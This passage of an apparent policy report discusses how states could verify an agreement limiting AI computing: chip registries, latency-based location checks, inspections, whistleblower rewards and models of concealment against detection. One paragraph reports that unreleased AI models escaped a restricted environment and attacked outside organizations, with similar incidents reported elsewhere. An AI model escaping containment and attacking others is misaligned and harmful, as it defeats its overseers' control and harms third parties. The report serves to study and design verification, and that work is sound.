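Declarations change what an inspector has to prove. A government looking from outside must work out whether a data center is dangerous. Under the draft, an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100e is a violation whatever it computes, so an inspector who finds one doesn't need to see its code. Declarations also shorten the list of suspected sites, because inspectors can visit the declared ones and cross them off.

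A chip registry would help locate hardware whose owner is known but whose address is not. Each government would list the location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips in its clusters. It would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, which would remove uncertainty about old chips from the count. Governments could also pay people to hand in small clusters and broken chips. The registry would still depend on old sales records for chips that smugglers have already moved.

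Location checks would show whether registered chips had moved between inspections. A trusted server sends the chip a question that it can answer only by using its secret key, and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers can narrow the area further. If many chips stopped replying at once, that would also be a warning.

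Scher and Thiergart say the main weakness is that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Rahman adds that today's chips lack this feature, and that many can't have it added later. Owners of chips that could have it added might refuse the software update. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop chip security that could withstand a capable state. Until then, inspectors would have to count the chips in person and install cameras to make sure none left the building.

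Short-notice inspections are useful when a building looks suspicious from outside but could be many things, because the racks and cooling equipment of a large data center are obvious from inside. Inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, for example, because smelters use about as much power as large data centers. Rahman cites the inspections the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear sites, up to 18 a year. At that rate, visiting the 239 sites flagged in the earlier false-alarm example would take 13 years, so an AI agreement would need many more inspections or much better leads.

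Inspections would also need a quick approval process. The draft gives the power to approve them to a council whose first members are the United States and China. If either country could veto inspections on its own territory, the other would lose access to the sites it most wanted to see.

Rewards for whistleblowers help expose a government that lies in its declarations, because some of its employees know the truth. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay people for reporting illegal exports of AI chips. Rahman would extend these rewards to people who report illegal training runs.

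### How well these measures might work

Rahman rates six measures by how well they would work against a developer who spreads a banned training run over many small sites.

| Measure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
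| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Limit on memory in unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman recommends the last four. None of the six rates high against a state, but Rahman expects those four, combined with ordinary intelligence work, to make hidden projects detectable again. These are informed judgments, since nobody has run such a system for AI.

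The draft agreement measures clusters only by their speed, a flaw the memory limit would fix. With limits on both speed and memory, an unregistered project would need about five times as many sites to produce an equally good model, and the extra sites would make the project easier to expose.

Rahman and the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues disagree about how useful whistleblowers would be. Rahman rates them low against states, because one country's whistleblower programme can't easily reach people inside another country's secret project. Scher and colleagues rate them very useful for checking on other countries, whatever the size of the cluster, because they can provide information that foreign inspectors could not otherwise get. They also expect many people to be worried about AI by the time such an agreement exists, which would make employees more willing to come forward. Both could be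 right, since whistleblowers may be the best chance of exposing a state's project even if that chance is poor. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself. Three are technical:

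- Security features inside the chips would record what they do.
- Network taps would copy the data that passes between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the work the operator declared.
- Sensors would measure things such as power use, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing.

The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

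Taps and sensors are most useful at sites that inspectors already know about, because they have to find a building before they can install anything in it. To find a hidden site, inspectors would depend heavily on the three human layers: whistleblower rewards, interviews and foreign recruiters. These layers could fail together, because a state with loyal, well-trained staff could defeat all three.

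The human layers could start almost immediately, but the technical ones need research that has barely begun. For example, engineers would have to learn how to estimate how much a cluster has computed from its power use, and how to check that a chip matches its published design. Rival governments would also need a small data center they both trusted, where they could analyse the evidence without revealing secrets. By IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on such technology.

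Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't verify compliance with rules about data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They make the pessimistic assumptions that training spreads easily over small sites, algorithms improve fast, and militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that the rules must also cover.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term, because access can often replace technology. An inspector who is allowed to stay in a data center doesn't need chips that report their own location. They also like the idea of limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but couldn't contribute efficiently to a larger training run. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment.

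If inspectors can't tell what a set of chips is doing, the draft agreement requires the operator to switch the chips off. That would work now, but IFP warns that without better technology, an agreement to slow AI down could turn into an agreement to stop it.

Even with all these rights, the inspector would have trouble finding a project run by a government that hid chips before the registry began and can rely on its staff to keep the secret. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could secretly acquire up to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity for a project of this kind.

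### How much more capable the searcher's AI must be

The third searcher relies on its capability margin, which is how far its AI exceeds what human organizations can do. The margin it needs depends on the task.

The main difficulty in reading satellite images is their volume. The world's land outside Antarctica covers about 135 million square kilometres. An analyst who spent 30 seconds on each square 500 metres across would need about 2,250 years of full-time work to look at all of it once. An AI only as good as the analyst could finish in about six days on 1,000 H100s, if it wrote 1,000 tokens about each square and each chip produced 1,000 tokens per second.

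The images would probably cost more than the analysis. One complete set would cost about $2 billion at $15 per square kilometre. The AI would also have to be accurate, because wrongly flagging one square in a thousand would produce 540,000 false alarms. A human-level AI could also compare the world's customs records, building permits and power contracts, if the records exist and the searcher can get them.

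To break into networks or persuade people to talk, the searcher has to outmatch the defenders and their AI. AI can already get into some real systems. IFP describes how several copies of unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a restricted environment in July 2026 and attacked outside organizations. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but simpler incidents. But none of the targets was a covert project that expected a great power to search for it.

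IFP also estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the leading ones by about eight months, and that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks doubles roughly every five months. Together, these estimates imply that the leader would have about a threefold advantage, which is useful but far from overwhelming. A defender can also disconnect its computers from outside networks, and the searcher would then have to look for a cooperative insider. If the results were independent, a searcher with a 95% chance of success against each of 40 projects would succeed against all of them only 13% of the time.

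A sufficiently capable AI might be able to find a covert project without breaking in. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could work out secrets from unprotected information. Anne Neuberger, a former White House security adviser, told them that enemies could use AI to find Americans "because we have patterns in the way we do operations". A covert project would have patterns too, such as deliveries, working hours and specialists who move to the same town. Pruet and colleagues leave open how much an AI could infer from such patterns.

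Isolated sites that emit little are the hardest to find, because sensors may record too little evidence to interpret, and a more capable AI can't recover details they never recorded. A site with 10,000 H100e can release 10 MW of heat from a building of 2,000 square metres. That is five times the midday sunlight on its roof, which is about one kilowatt per square metre. A hundred H100s release only about 130 kilowatts. In a building with a roof of 1,000 square metres, that is 13% of the midday sunlight, and ordinary machinery could produce as much.

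A more capable AI might notice fainter signs of a rival project and combine them better, but it would still need enough signs to locate the project. If the project's chips could be in any of a billion buildings, seven independent signs, each 30 times as likely at the right building as at any other, would identify the building with about 96% confidence. With only four such signs, the confidence would be less than 0.1%.

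The searcher would probably need better sensors or physical access to find such a site. A capable AI might design new sensors quickly, but someone would still have to build and install them. Yudkowsky's hypothetical machines would go everywhere, in effect inspecting the whole world without permission. They would require an AI with superhuman engineering ability and the means to build its designs, which is a much larger margin of capability than reading images requires.

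### When the other side has AI too

A rival could use its own AI to hide its project. Pruet and colleagues think AI might make secrets easier to uncover but also make discoveries made inside a small data center almost impossible to detect from outside.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) mathematically model the contest between hiding and detecting secret nuclear weapons programmes. They score concealment technology at 20 in 2025 and detection technology at 50. In their model, concealment improves quickly at first, then levels off at 120, because even a perfect design needs bulky equipment and materials. Detection improves in steps, because governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis, as they did after discovering Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

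In the basic version of the model,

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

where the gap is the concealment score minus the detection score. If concealment is five points behind, the chance is 89%. If it is five points ahead, the chance is 21%. When the two sides are nearly even, a small improvement on either side therefore makes a large difference.

The table shows the chance that at least one secret programme goes undetected over ten years. "Large upgrades" means three big improvements in detection, starting in the first year, instead of two modest ones from the third year on. The last two columns assume that states attempt secret programmes up to four times as often once hiding becomes much easier.

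| Concealment technology doubles every | Modest upgrades | Large upgrades | Modest upgrades, more attempts | Large upgrades, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

If concealment improves slowly, large early upgrades to detection remove almost all the risk. If it doubles every seven months, they only delay the point at which concealment overtakes detection from about 13 months to about 17. Allison and Herzog find that when concealment improves quickly, making an upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than doubling its size does.

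The model is meant as a way to think about the problem, and many of its numbers were chosen because they seemed plausible. It also leaves out most of the politics that lead a state to seek nuclear weapons.

Some of its assumptions fit AI projects badly. Unlike a nuclear programme, an AI project can keep shrinking until it reaches the compute floor, so it may be able to hide better. However, a searcher with the best AI could improve its analysis continuously instead of waiting for a crisis. The hidden project's own AI might also be weaker, because hiding limits how much computing the project can use. But the project could download a model only months behind the leaders, so a searcher shouldn't count on having a much better AI for long.

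### Controlling new chips

When concealment improves as fast as in the last row, Allison and Herzog think governments gain more by restricting the technology itself, or by reducing states' desire for the weapons, than by improving detection. For AI, chips are probably the easiest technology to restrict.

The draft agreement would track every new AI chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared facility, and would halt production wherever inspectors couldn't track the chips. Few companies would need watching, because only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need.

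A hidden stock of chips shrinks as chips fail, unless new ones replace them. Suppose a search misses 750,000 H100e and a fifth of the working chips fail each year. If no new chips get through, about 246,000 H100e are left after five years, so what the search missed matters less each year, as long as algorithms don't improve. If smugglers bring in 150,000 H100e a year, they replace every chip that fails and the stock stays the same size.

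Better algorithms counteract chip failures by letting the remaining chips do more. The table shows how much the hidden chips could achieve after five years without replacements, relative to a starting value of 1. The two failure rates correspond roughly to Epoch AI's estimate that a typical chip lasts three to six years.

| Share of hidden chips that fail each year | No progress in algorithms | 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year |
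|---|---|---|---|
| One in six | 0.4 | 3 | 98 |
| One in three | 0.13 | 1 | 32 |

Scher and colleagues would ban most research on better algorithms. Rahman, after corresponding with them, assumes that algorithms would still improve by about 50% a year under their agreement. At that rate, the hidden chips would stay as dangerous as before if a third of them failed each year, and would become more dangerous if fewer failed. With one in six failing each year, the danger would shrink only if algorithms improved by less than 20% a year.
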